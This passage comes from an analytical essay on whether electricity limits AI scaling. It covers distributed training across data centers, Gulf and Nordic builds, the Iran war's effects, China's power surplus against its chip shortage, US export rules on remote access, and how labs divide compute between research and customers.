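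Newer versions may have reduced the loss. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and sends them in turn, so data crosses the link steadily instead of in bursts. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google introduced in April 2026, also lets sites train without waiting for one another, and a site that fails can rejoin later. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the merged parameters back.

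*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization on those links. In a simulation with eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while the conventional method needed 198. Models trained with the two methods scored 64.1% and 64.4% on a set of benchmarks.

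The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), simulates a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that some chip fails about every half minute. Conventional training that can adjust the number of chips it uses as they fail and recover spent 58% of its time on useful work. Decoupled DiLoCo, with the chips split into eight independent groups, spent 88%. Douillard's announcement shows a wider gap, 88% against 27%, because its baseline is conventional training that cannot make this adjustment.

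In another experiment, the team added chips for part of each run to imitate sites with spare capacity only at certain hours. When the number of groups rose from four to as many as sixteen, the run finished in 62% of the usual time with the same total compute and no visible loss of quality. A lab could apply the same technique to use power that is available at night but not in the afternoon.

These are good results for small models. The team tested quality on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its largest run by compute trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is more than 3,000 times larger. The team argues that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, though shortcuts usually compare worse. Nobody outside a frontier lab can check this claim at frontier scale.

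Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization with approximate synchronization, which tolerates failed links better and leaves chips idle for less time. It performed about as well as DiLoCo. Lorica says the company Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters on clusters in the US and Asia, 9,000 miles apart, over a 25 gigabit link, and reported slightly better results than its baseline. But Lorica also cites an experiment in which a model trained across three supercomputers was worse than one trained centrally. The experiments used different models and methods, so they don't settle which approach will hold up.

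Some groups go further and pool computers over the public internet. As of December 2025, their largest pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models, according to Epoch AI. It thinks much larger runs of this kind are technically feasible but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. Frontier labs have little reason to try, since they can afford their own fiber.

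### Why labs still want large campuses

Splitting a run makes it more fragile. In synchronized training, every chip waits for the slowest, so one chip that runs 10% slow delays all the others by 10%. Patel and colleagues cite a ByteDance run in which utilization fell from 40% to 30% as more chips slowed down, until engineers removed them and restarted. This can happen in a single building, but long-distance links can also fail. Labs also need more complicated software to schedule the work and to save the run's state in many places at once. Decoupled DiLoCo would help with failures but might reduce quality somewhat.

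A company that builds 23 data centers also needs permits from 23 sets of local officials, and the fiber between the sites crosses state lines. Given how American voters treated data centers in November 2026, some of those places would probably refuse. But each refusal would lose a divided project only about 4% of its power, while a single 10 GW campus would lose all of it.

Small sites also face grid limits. Lorica cites a San Francisco simulation in which two AI sites with a combined demand of 11 MW overloaded a transformer. Half of the 55 utility pricing plans in one analysis set the threshold for a large customer at 25 MW or less. A new rule in parts of the eastern United States counts related facilities within a mile of each other as one when their combined demand reaches 50 MW, so a developer can't avoid the requirements by splitting a campus into neighboring sites.

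Epoch AI also objects that future training methods may need constant communication among all the chips. Scattered sites couldn't run such methods, while a single campus could run them and any method designed for scattered sites. Recent trends favor scattered sites, but a data center lasts longer than trends in training methods, so a lab that builds one large campus can use either kind of method.

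Transformer infers from the labs' pursuit of giant sites that splitting a run must make training substantially less efficient. This is plausible but not compelling, since a lab might prefer one site simply because it is easier to build and operate, even if splitting reduced efficiency by only a few percent. Nvidia's efficiency loss of less than 4% fits that explanation better, at least for two sites.

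Utilities, by contrast, prefer several smaller customers in different regions to one 5 GW customer. A utility that builds lines and substations for one customer that large has a serious problem if the customer goes bankrupt or demand for AI falls. Smaller customers are less of a risk and are easier to replace if they leave.

Epoch AI expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and to split runs only when they must. According to Epoch AI, the IT power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which lets labs put off splitting runs. The developer Crusoe, for example, says its 1.8 GW site in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW. For clusters above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects labs to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

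### The limit that remains

Splitting a run therefore gives labs a credible way around a power shortage at one site, with only a modest penalty if they have dedicated fiber and can use large batches. But a 10 GW run still needs 10 GW in total, whether at one site or 23. Ten gigawatts is a third of the capacity that all the world's AI chips required at the end of 2025. If splitting slows training by 5%, the run also uses slightly more energy.

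Splitting a run across data centers can increase the total power available to a lab by letting it use spare capacity that is too small or too remote for a large campus. Epoch AI's design depends on this. But the gain stops once the lab, its competitors and other new data centers have taken the useful spare capacity. Epoch AI's conclusion that power is unlikely to slow AI scaling much therefore needs evidence about total supply as well as a working network between sites.

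Splitting a run across data centers lets a lab with ten 100 MW sites train on up to 1 GW instead of 100 MW, but the lab's total power is still 1 GW. If one run uses all ten sites, the lab has no power left for customers or experiments until the run ends. Patel and colleagues saw in 2024 that training could run short of power while inference still had room. Splitting largely removes that disadvantage, because training can now use the same scattered sites as inference. When total power is short, the lab has to choose between them.

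## Building abroad, and what China's spare power shows

A lab can add to its total power by building abroad, and supporters of the deployment claim count on this option. American labs and their partners have announced several gigawatts of foreign capacity, but little of it is running yet. China is in the opposite position, with far more electricity than its AI industry uses and too few advanced chips.

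### How far a data center can be from its users

A training cluster exchanges little data with the outside world. Twenty trillion tokens of text take up roughly 80 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry to another continent in under two hours. A finished model with 3 trillion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 3 terabytes, which the same link can carry back in four minutes.

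Most inference can also happen far away. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 km from New York, so a signal's round trip takes at least 110 milliseconds, or about 230 if the cables take detours like those in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia. Few users would notice an extra quarter of a second before a long answer. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, or when an AI agent repeatedly calls programs on the user's computer. Two hundred such calls would add about 46 seconds. Some hospitals, banks and governments also refuse to let their data leave the country. But a lot of inference could still move, so electricity abroad could relieve a power shortage for inference almost as well as for training.

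### What is running and what is only announced

The best-known foreign project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is building it with American partners. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. In late October 2026, the first 200 MW, or 4% of the announced total, was not yet operating but was expected to start that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

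Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of data centers and says it is on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. At the time of the report, it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion, which would pay for about 80 MW at $30 billion per GW. Plans are smaller in the Nordic countries, which have cheap hydropower and cool air. OpenAI's Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025, was to start with 230 MW near Narvik.

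American projects also run far behind their announced totals. OpenAI's Stargate sites in the US had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW by 2029. But according to Epoch AI, every data center that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024 is in the United States, so labs have not yet had to leave the country to build their biggest clusters.

Even 200 MW would be useful for training. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 21 MW on current chips, so 200 MW could power nine at once.

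A shortage of American power may not be the main reason for building data centers in the Gulf. *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) cites a researcher who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the US. The UAE also has a harsh climate and a small workforce. The article suggests that AI companies plan data centers there partly to build ties with wealthy investors, whose AI investments reportedly total as much as $300 billion. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A data center in Abu Dhabi is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could not find power in the US.

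### Licenses, model weights and host governments

A lab that builds abroad needs permission from both Washington and the host country, because the US controls exports of advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule that took effect on November 19, chips bound for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore or Brazil need a license. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. An American lab can therefore expand fairly freely in Malaysia, but a policy change in Washington could leave a finished data center in Abu Dhabi without chips.

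The lab also has to protect its model weights, the values of the model's parameters. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and 3 terabytes of weights fit on a few portable drives. The November rule abolished an export classification for weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, which leaves labs with more of the responsibility for protecting them.

Inference abroad also requires a copy of the weights, but a lab can choose which models to send and keep its strongest ones at home. Training a new frontier model abroad puts the lab's most valuable secret at the foreign site before anyone else has seen it. A lab concerned about security might therefore prefer to train at home and serve users from abroad, even though training tolerates distance better than inference does.

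Host governments are harder to replace than American utilities. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. In the United States, 5 GW is about 1% of average generation. A government that commits so much of its electricity to one project will expect some influence over it, and in a hot summer it may have to choose between supplying the data center and supplying its own citizens. Abu Dhabi's state-backed institutions are also OpenAI's customers and potential investors, so a dispute over electricity could affect the company's funding too.

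### The Iran war

The US and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran attacked targets in neighboring Gulf states, including Amazon and Oracle data centers, and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. You's April analysis is about what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

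The closure cut off about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. American prices stayed stable because the US produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not get more American gas by offering higher prices.

| Part of the AI supply chain | Threat from a long war | Risk of disruption, according to You |
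|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy and helium shortages | Low |
| Data centers in the US | Energy prices | Low |
| Data centers in Europe and in Asia outside the Gulf | Energy prices | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Attacks and political risk | Medium to high |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas revenue | High |

The cost-share argument also applies to chip factories and existing data centers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, spent under 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity, and You estimates that power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its production. A working H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000, so its owner would keep it running even if power prices rose severely.

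Planned data centers are more exposed. You thinks a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could lead developers to cancel some projects. For the 1 GW site in the earlier example, a 70% rise in electricity prices adds 6% to the annual cost at $60 per megawatt-hour and 12% at the average American commercial price, so the risk of cancellation is greatest where power is already expensive. Some of the canceled capacity might move to the US, which would then need more power.

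You concluded that the war would probably not matter much for the industry as a whole, and doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. Losing Gulf money might matter more, although it amounted to tens of billions of dollars a year when total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion.

A two-week ceasefire began on April 8 and was extended later that month, but Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) reported that an Iranian negotiator still called reopening the strait impossible. By September, the UAE was revising its plan for the 5 GW campus, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that several smaller, fortified sites would replace the single campus. Labs can link such sites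 by fiber for a training run, at some extra cost, so the new design need not rule out large runs.

Construction in Abu Dhabi continued through the war. The Middle East Institute notes that the Gulf's electricity supply suffered no lasting damage, and suggests that the war might even strengthen the case for building there, since it exposed how much Asian economies depend on Gulf fuel. You's judgment has held up fairly well so far, but the war showed that a gigawatt in the Gulf is not a perfect substitute for one in Texas.

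### China has the power but not the chips

China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 1,200 GW and 2.4 times as much as the US. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China aims to add 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. At the five-to-one ratio of capacity to steady demand that Epoch AI uses for solar, 1,000 GW of wind and solar plants could support 200 GW of steady demand, more than six times what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025, though most of the new electricity will go to other customers.

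China also has a large reserve margin, the amount by which its capacity exceeds peak demand. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, puts it at 80% to 100%, compared with about 15% for a typical American grid (Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*). If this counts wind and solar at full capacity, it overstates the spare power available on a calm evening. But Fishman says China could run idle coal plants if AI demand outgrew its renewables.

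Despite all this power, Chinese data centers are small by American standards. In November 2026, Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). They measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, because nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Blurred fan blades and water vapor above the cooling towers indicated which buildings were operating. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside.

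The Horinger site in China has an estimated capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, with a range of about 3% to 12%. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger.

Part of the gap comes from less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 170 MW, which is about 2,100 watts for each H100's worth of computing, compared with about 840 for Nvidia's GB200. If Colossus 2 is as efficient as the GB200, efficiency accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the fourteen-fold gap, and the American site's higher power draw accounts for the remaining factor of 5.6. The United States has the larger load despite its tighter grid because it has the chips to use the electricity.

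China could supply the power for a much larger site even with Huawei's chips. To match Colossus 2, Horinger would need about 2.4 GW of IT power, which is 0.2% of what China generates on average. The extra electricity would also be affordable, since using 2.5 times as much power raises the total cost of a 1 GW site by only about 12% in the base case. Spare electricity can therefore make up for the chips' inefficiency, but it can't solve a chip shortage. Horinger would need about 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C chips to match Colossus 2, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

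Horinger seems to have room for more chips. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the racks there are empty, based on the reported occupancy of the surrounding development zone. By the 10% test, chips are the binding constraint at Horinger, as at Birch.

Future sites may have the same problem. DeepSeek is preparing a data center of about 1 GW in Inner Mongolia that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips. Based on Epoch AI's projections for the same chip at Horinger, 160,000 of them would draw roughly 280 MW and provide about as much compute as Horinger has now. DeepSeek would need a much larger order to use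 the whole gigawatt.

The shortage is mainly due to export controls, which restrict China's access to the equipment for making advanced chips and memory. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

### Chinese labs go abroad for chips

Chinese developers have also built up capacity abroad, but to get chips rather than electricity. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Foreign data centers let Chinese companies rent American chips they could not legally import. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts this rented capacity at the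 equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the American rule of November 19 should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides significant compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

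The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s, which need only 1.1 MW of IT power. The rule measures compute in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the limit is 12 million. The limit applies to the combined total at linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid it by renting a few hundred chips at each of several connected sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

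Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, unnamed sources said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

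These reports describe expectations, and compute is only part of the problem. Z.ai was already late, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In November, Z.ai released a smaller model that it says matches others three to four times the size. Still, labs near the frontier rarely estimate how much losing compute would slow them down, as Moonshot did, and the loss it considered has nothing to do with electricity.

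The Business Times also reports that Asian data centers are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Any capacity that becomes available already has power and chips, so a US lab could use it much sooner than capacity at a new site.

### Jensen Huang's argument

In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "China is going to win the AI race", and gave its advantage in electricity as a reason. Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power. OpenAI has warned the US government of an "electron gap" with China.

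Epoch AI replied in December 2025 that even with unlimited power, China's chips would still be too few and too low in quality. Horinger supports this for now, but Huang was making a prediction. If China eventually makes enough good chips, it could switch them on quickly, while American companies might still be waiting for grid connections. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. The US also imports many of its transformers, some from China.

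Huang's prediction looks doubtful for this decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in compute per gigabyte of that memory to grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. After 2030 the forecasts are much less certain, and China's electricity could matter more.

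Huang also has an interest in the debate, because export controls keep Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. He has said that DeepSeek running on Huawei's hardware would be a "horrible outcome" for America. It is easier to argue that Nvidia should be allowed to sell in China if China is going to win anyway. OpenAI has an interest too, since it wants faster permits for power plants, but neither interest makes the argument wrong.

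China's experience is good evidence that ample power is not enough to build frontier computing capacity. But it is little help in judging whether power limits a lab that has plenty of chips. A lab in Alder's position would still gain from every extra megawatt. The countries also differ in software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which is one reason Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips. The comparison does suggest that America's power problems have not been severe enough to make it lose the lead in compute, though American labs might have had a larger lead with a grid like China's.

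## Who gives way when computing is short

A lab may have less computing capacity than it wants even if it pays a premium for power, splits its training runs and builds abroad. According to the deployment claim, the shortage then falls on customers, because labs give priority to developing the next model. How far that is true depends on how a lab divides its chips between research and customers, and on how much computing the frontier labs can take from everyone else.

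### Dividing 5 GW inside a lab

A lab gets the most value from its chips when one more chip would be worth the same in research as in serving customers. If another thousand chips would earn $30 million a year from customers but would be worth $50 million to research, the lab should move chips to research. As it does, researchers move on to less promising experiments and the lab turns away better-paying customers, until the two values are equal. Nobody can observe the value of research directly, so the lab has to guess it from what a better model might earn later.

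This rule gives research no special protection. When capacity shrinks, the split depends on how steeply the value of another chip rises in each use as chips become scarce. Take a lab with 5 GW that divides it evenly between R&D and customers, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, and suppose it loses 10%. The new split satisfies

(R ÷ 2.5)^−a = (S ÷ 2.5)^−b, with R + S = 4.5,

where R and S are the gigawatts left for research and for serving customers. If research loses 1% of its compute, the value of another research chip rises by about a percent, and b is the same measure for serving.

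A protected minimum for research changes the result if it is higher than the amount the rule would give.

| How the lab divides the loss | Research | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum, a = b | 2.25 GW (−10%) | 2.25 GW (−10%) |
| No minimum, a twice b | 2.33 GW (−7%) | 2.17 GW (−13%) |
| No minimum, b twice a | 2.17 GW (−13%) | 2.33 GW (−7%) |
| Minimum of 2.4 GW for research | 2.4 GW (−4%) | 2.1 GW (−16%) |
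| Minimum of 2.5 GW for research | 2.5 GW (no loss) | 2.0 GW (−20%) |

Without a minimum, research can lose more than customers do. Greenblatt's formula suggests that a is about 0.55 if the lab values each bit of progress equally. Customers bear the larger loss only if b is lower than that, which requires the lab to have many customers who are worth nearly the same to it. With a minimum of 2.4 or 2.5 GW, a and b no longer matter, at least for the cases in the table. A minimum of 2 GW would have no effect in any of them.

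In this example, the shortage slows research only modestly. If R&D loses 10% of its compute and the lab protects its final runs, a year's worth of AI progress takes about two weeks longer by Greenblatt's formula. The effect on customers depends heavily on their initial share of the lab's compute. Anthropic uses about two-thirds of its compute for R&D. With that split, a 5 GW lab that fully protects research has to take the whole 0.5 GW from the 1.67 GW that serves customers, a 30% cut.

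The loss may be even more concentrated, because some of the computing that serves customers is hard to move. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that these services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and a developer may have no control over chips that a cloud company uses this way. If the lab cannot move 0.5 GW of the 1.67 GW, customers of its own products lose 43% of the computing that serves them.

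### Anthropic's minimum for research

Anthropic divides its compute among model development, its own staff's use of its models, and customers, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an interview published on May 13, 2026 (Invest Like the Best, *Krishna Rao*, 2026). Rao said there is "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if this makes it harder to serve customers (transcript in Sozai, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*). He explained that the returns to having the best model are extremely high, especially among business customers.

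Above the minimum, Anthropic seems to follow something close to the equal-value rule. Each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the company compares the likely returns. It can reassign chips at fairly short notice because it has spent years making its software run on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic is also generous with compute for its own staff. Rao said that if employees stopped using Anthropic's models, the compute they freed could serve billions of dollars of revenue. This needn't be a large share of the company's chips. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on compute for customers brought in more than $5 of revenue, so $2 billion of revenue took less than $400 million of compute. But if enough customers were waiting, Anthropic was giving up a lot of immediate revenue to develop models faster.

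Anthropic had been rationing access to Claude, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, and some subscribers to its programming tool, Claude Code, had lower limits at peak hours. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center where xAI had trained Grok 3. The same day, it doubled subscribers' five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, removed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers, and raised the limits for software developers who use its Opus models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the deal was meant to raise subscribers' limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

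This is close to a real-life version of the 10% test. Colossus 1 added the equivalent of about a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and customers got at least some of it immediately. We would expect this if a minimum had been protecting research at customers' expense. But companies announce higher usage limits and rarely announce that researchers got more chips, so research may have received a share too. Also, subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so limiting their use costs the company little revenue at first, which makes them an obvious group to restrict even at a lab with no minimum for research.

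Rao did not say how high the minimum is, so outsiders can't tell how often it matters. Rao also had reason to stress research, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and its case to investors rests on having the best models. But the prospectus supports Rao's claim. The share of compute that served customers fell between 2025 and early 2026, while Anthropic was turning away demand.

### Taking computing from everyone else

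A lab can avoid this choice as long as it can get compute from someone else. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that buyers had acquired AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If chips take three months after sale to enter service, about 16 million were running. The five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) probably had under half of that.

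Epoch AI's later estimates for the individual labs make it possible to check the total.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

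The five labs' share is probably under half, but it rises to 51% if chips take six months to enter service, because only about 12 million would then have been running. The figures for the Google and Meta labs are especially uncertain because both parent companies also use AI chips for other purposes. Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 2.5 million for DeepMind.

The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller developers' models, open models that anyone can download, image and video generators, scientific software, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. This capacity already has power, so a lab that takes over some of it doesn't have to wait for a grid connection.

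Anthropic is renting Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and more than 300 MW of capacity, from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that SpaceX recorded a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or $15 billion a year. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 per H100-hour. The price also covers part of Colossus 2, but even if half of it were for Colossus 2, Anthropic would be paying about $2.85 per H100-hour for Colossus 1, twice the $1.40 that an H100 costs to run in Dylan Patel's example. Electricity for 300 MW costs about $250 million a year at the average American industrial price, less than 2% of the rent.

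However, the rental does not show a frontier lab displacing ordinary users, because Colossus 1 already belonged to one of the five labs. It held about half of the compute that xAI had at the end of 2025, and Elon Musk said SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. So the chips went from a lab with a newer site and fewer customers to a lab that could earn more from them. By October, Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

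Rental prices are better evidence of pressure on everyone else. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. After that increase, a company with a fixed budget can rent 23% fewer hours, whereas a doubling of the electricity price would reduce its hours by only 7%. Startups and researchers who rent by the hour pay the higher price immediately. The increase could reflect a shortage of either electricity or chips, since both would make a working chip more valuable.

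Some users of computing can refuse to give up their chips to AI labs. Many companies have rented chips for years ahead, so a lab would have to buy them out. Meta and Google also earn a great deal from recommendation systems, the software that selects posts, videos and advertisements. Meta credits AI recommendations for much of a 5% increase in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% increase for video on Instagram. Epoch AI thinks improvements of this kind could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year, so these companies won't readily give up the chips to a chatbot developer.

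Frontier labs could even be the ones to give way. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Rolfes (2026) notes in *Anthropic*, an analysis for the research firm PitchBook, that SpaceX is also a competitor and that either side can end their rental agreement on 90 days' notice. Forlini reports that Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centers, partly to depend less on its rivals. Its partners in that program still have to find the sites and the power.

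### How long this room lasts

Labs can grow faster than the world's supply of compute only by taking a larger share of it. If a group of labs starts with share s and multiplies its compute by g each year, while the world total grows by a factor of w, then after t years

share = s × (g ÷ w)^t.

In Epoch AI's example, two leading labs together start with 20% of the world's compute, close to Epoch's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

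The table adds two variations. In one, all five labs grow together from their 38% share. In the other, a power shortage limits growth in the world's computing to a doubling each year, while the two leaders try to keep quadrupling theirs.

| Years from the start | Two leaders, world triples | All five labs, world triples | Two leaders, world doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 38% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 51% | 40% |
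| 2 | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| 3 | 47% | 90% | impossible |
| 4 | 63% | impossible | impossible |
| 5 | 84% | impossible | impossible |

Counting from the end of 2025, the two leaders would have half of the world's compute in early 2029. That is close to Dylan Patel's forecast that they will have most of it by 2028. The five labs together would reach 90% at the end of 2028, but their growth would probably slow well before that, because the users who earn the most from their chips would give them up last.

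In this calculation, a power shortage slows the growth of total compute and leaves the leading labs less time before they run out of room to expand their share. In the last column, they reach 80% of the total in two years instead of nearly five. During those two years their compute would still quadruple annually, so an outsider might conclude that power did not constrain them. But everyone else's compute would grow by only 50% in the first year, from 80% to 120% of the original world total, and then shrink by a third in the second.

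After that, the labs can grow only about as fast as the world's total compute. If chipmakers and data centers can triple that total each year, the labs' annual growth falls from a factor of four to three. If power allows only a doubling, it falls to two. A lab can still outgrow the others by taking compute from them, as Anthropic did in Memphis, but this doesn't let the frontier labs as a group grow faster. Each lab then has to make the choice in the 5 GW example and can no longer avoid it by paying more.

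Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and labs could train new models on the compute they had. Limits on spending, as well as on electricity, could slow growth in the world's total compute. To keep quadrupling their compute after that point, the leading labs would need the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

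### When lost sales reduce research

A serious objection to treating customers as the ones who give way is that their payments help buy the next round of chips, so a lab that restricts them today may have less compute for research a year later. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend about $448 billion by the end of 2030, mostly on infrastructure, and that, according to its filing, it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use, and many have no long-term contract. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its compute bills stay the same if demand slows.

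A lab that protects research from a shortage can still lose research capacity the next year. Suppose the 5 GW lab had planned to add 10 GW next year, with sales paying for half and investors for the other half. If it protects research completely, serving falls by 20%. If revenue falls by the same percentage, the lab can afford 1 GW less of new capacity. If it again divides capacity evenly between the two uses next year, research gets 0.5 GW less than planned.

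Without a minimum, customers lose 10% instead of 20%, and next year's research loses only 0.25 GW. The minimum therefore preserves 0.25 GW of research this year but takes away another 0.25 GW next year. The lab might still prefer this, since it will be nearly three times as large by then and the loss will matter less.

In practice the lost revenue would probably be less than 20%, because a lab can cut service to free users and flat-fee subscribers first, and it can raise its prices. A general power shortage might do less damage to research budgets than a shortage at one company. When only one lab is short of compute, its customers may move to a competitor, but when every lab is short, customers have no better alternative, and prices could rise enough that total revenue hardly falls.

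Investors can also cover a shortfall for a while. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Losing a fifth of its third-quarter 2026 revenue of $17 billion would cost it $3.4 billion a quarter, which it could cover for more than nine years. Even after using all of its cash, however, Anthropic would need about $75 billion a year to meet its spending commitments through the end of 2030, more than its entire revenue at the third-quarter rate.

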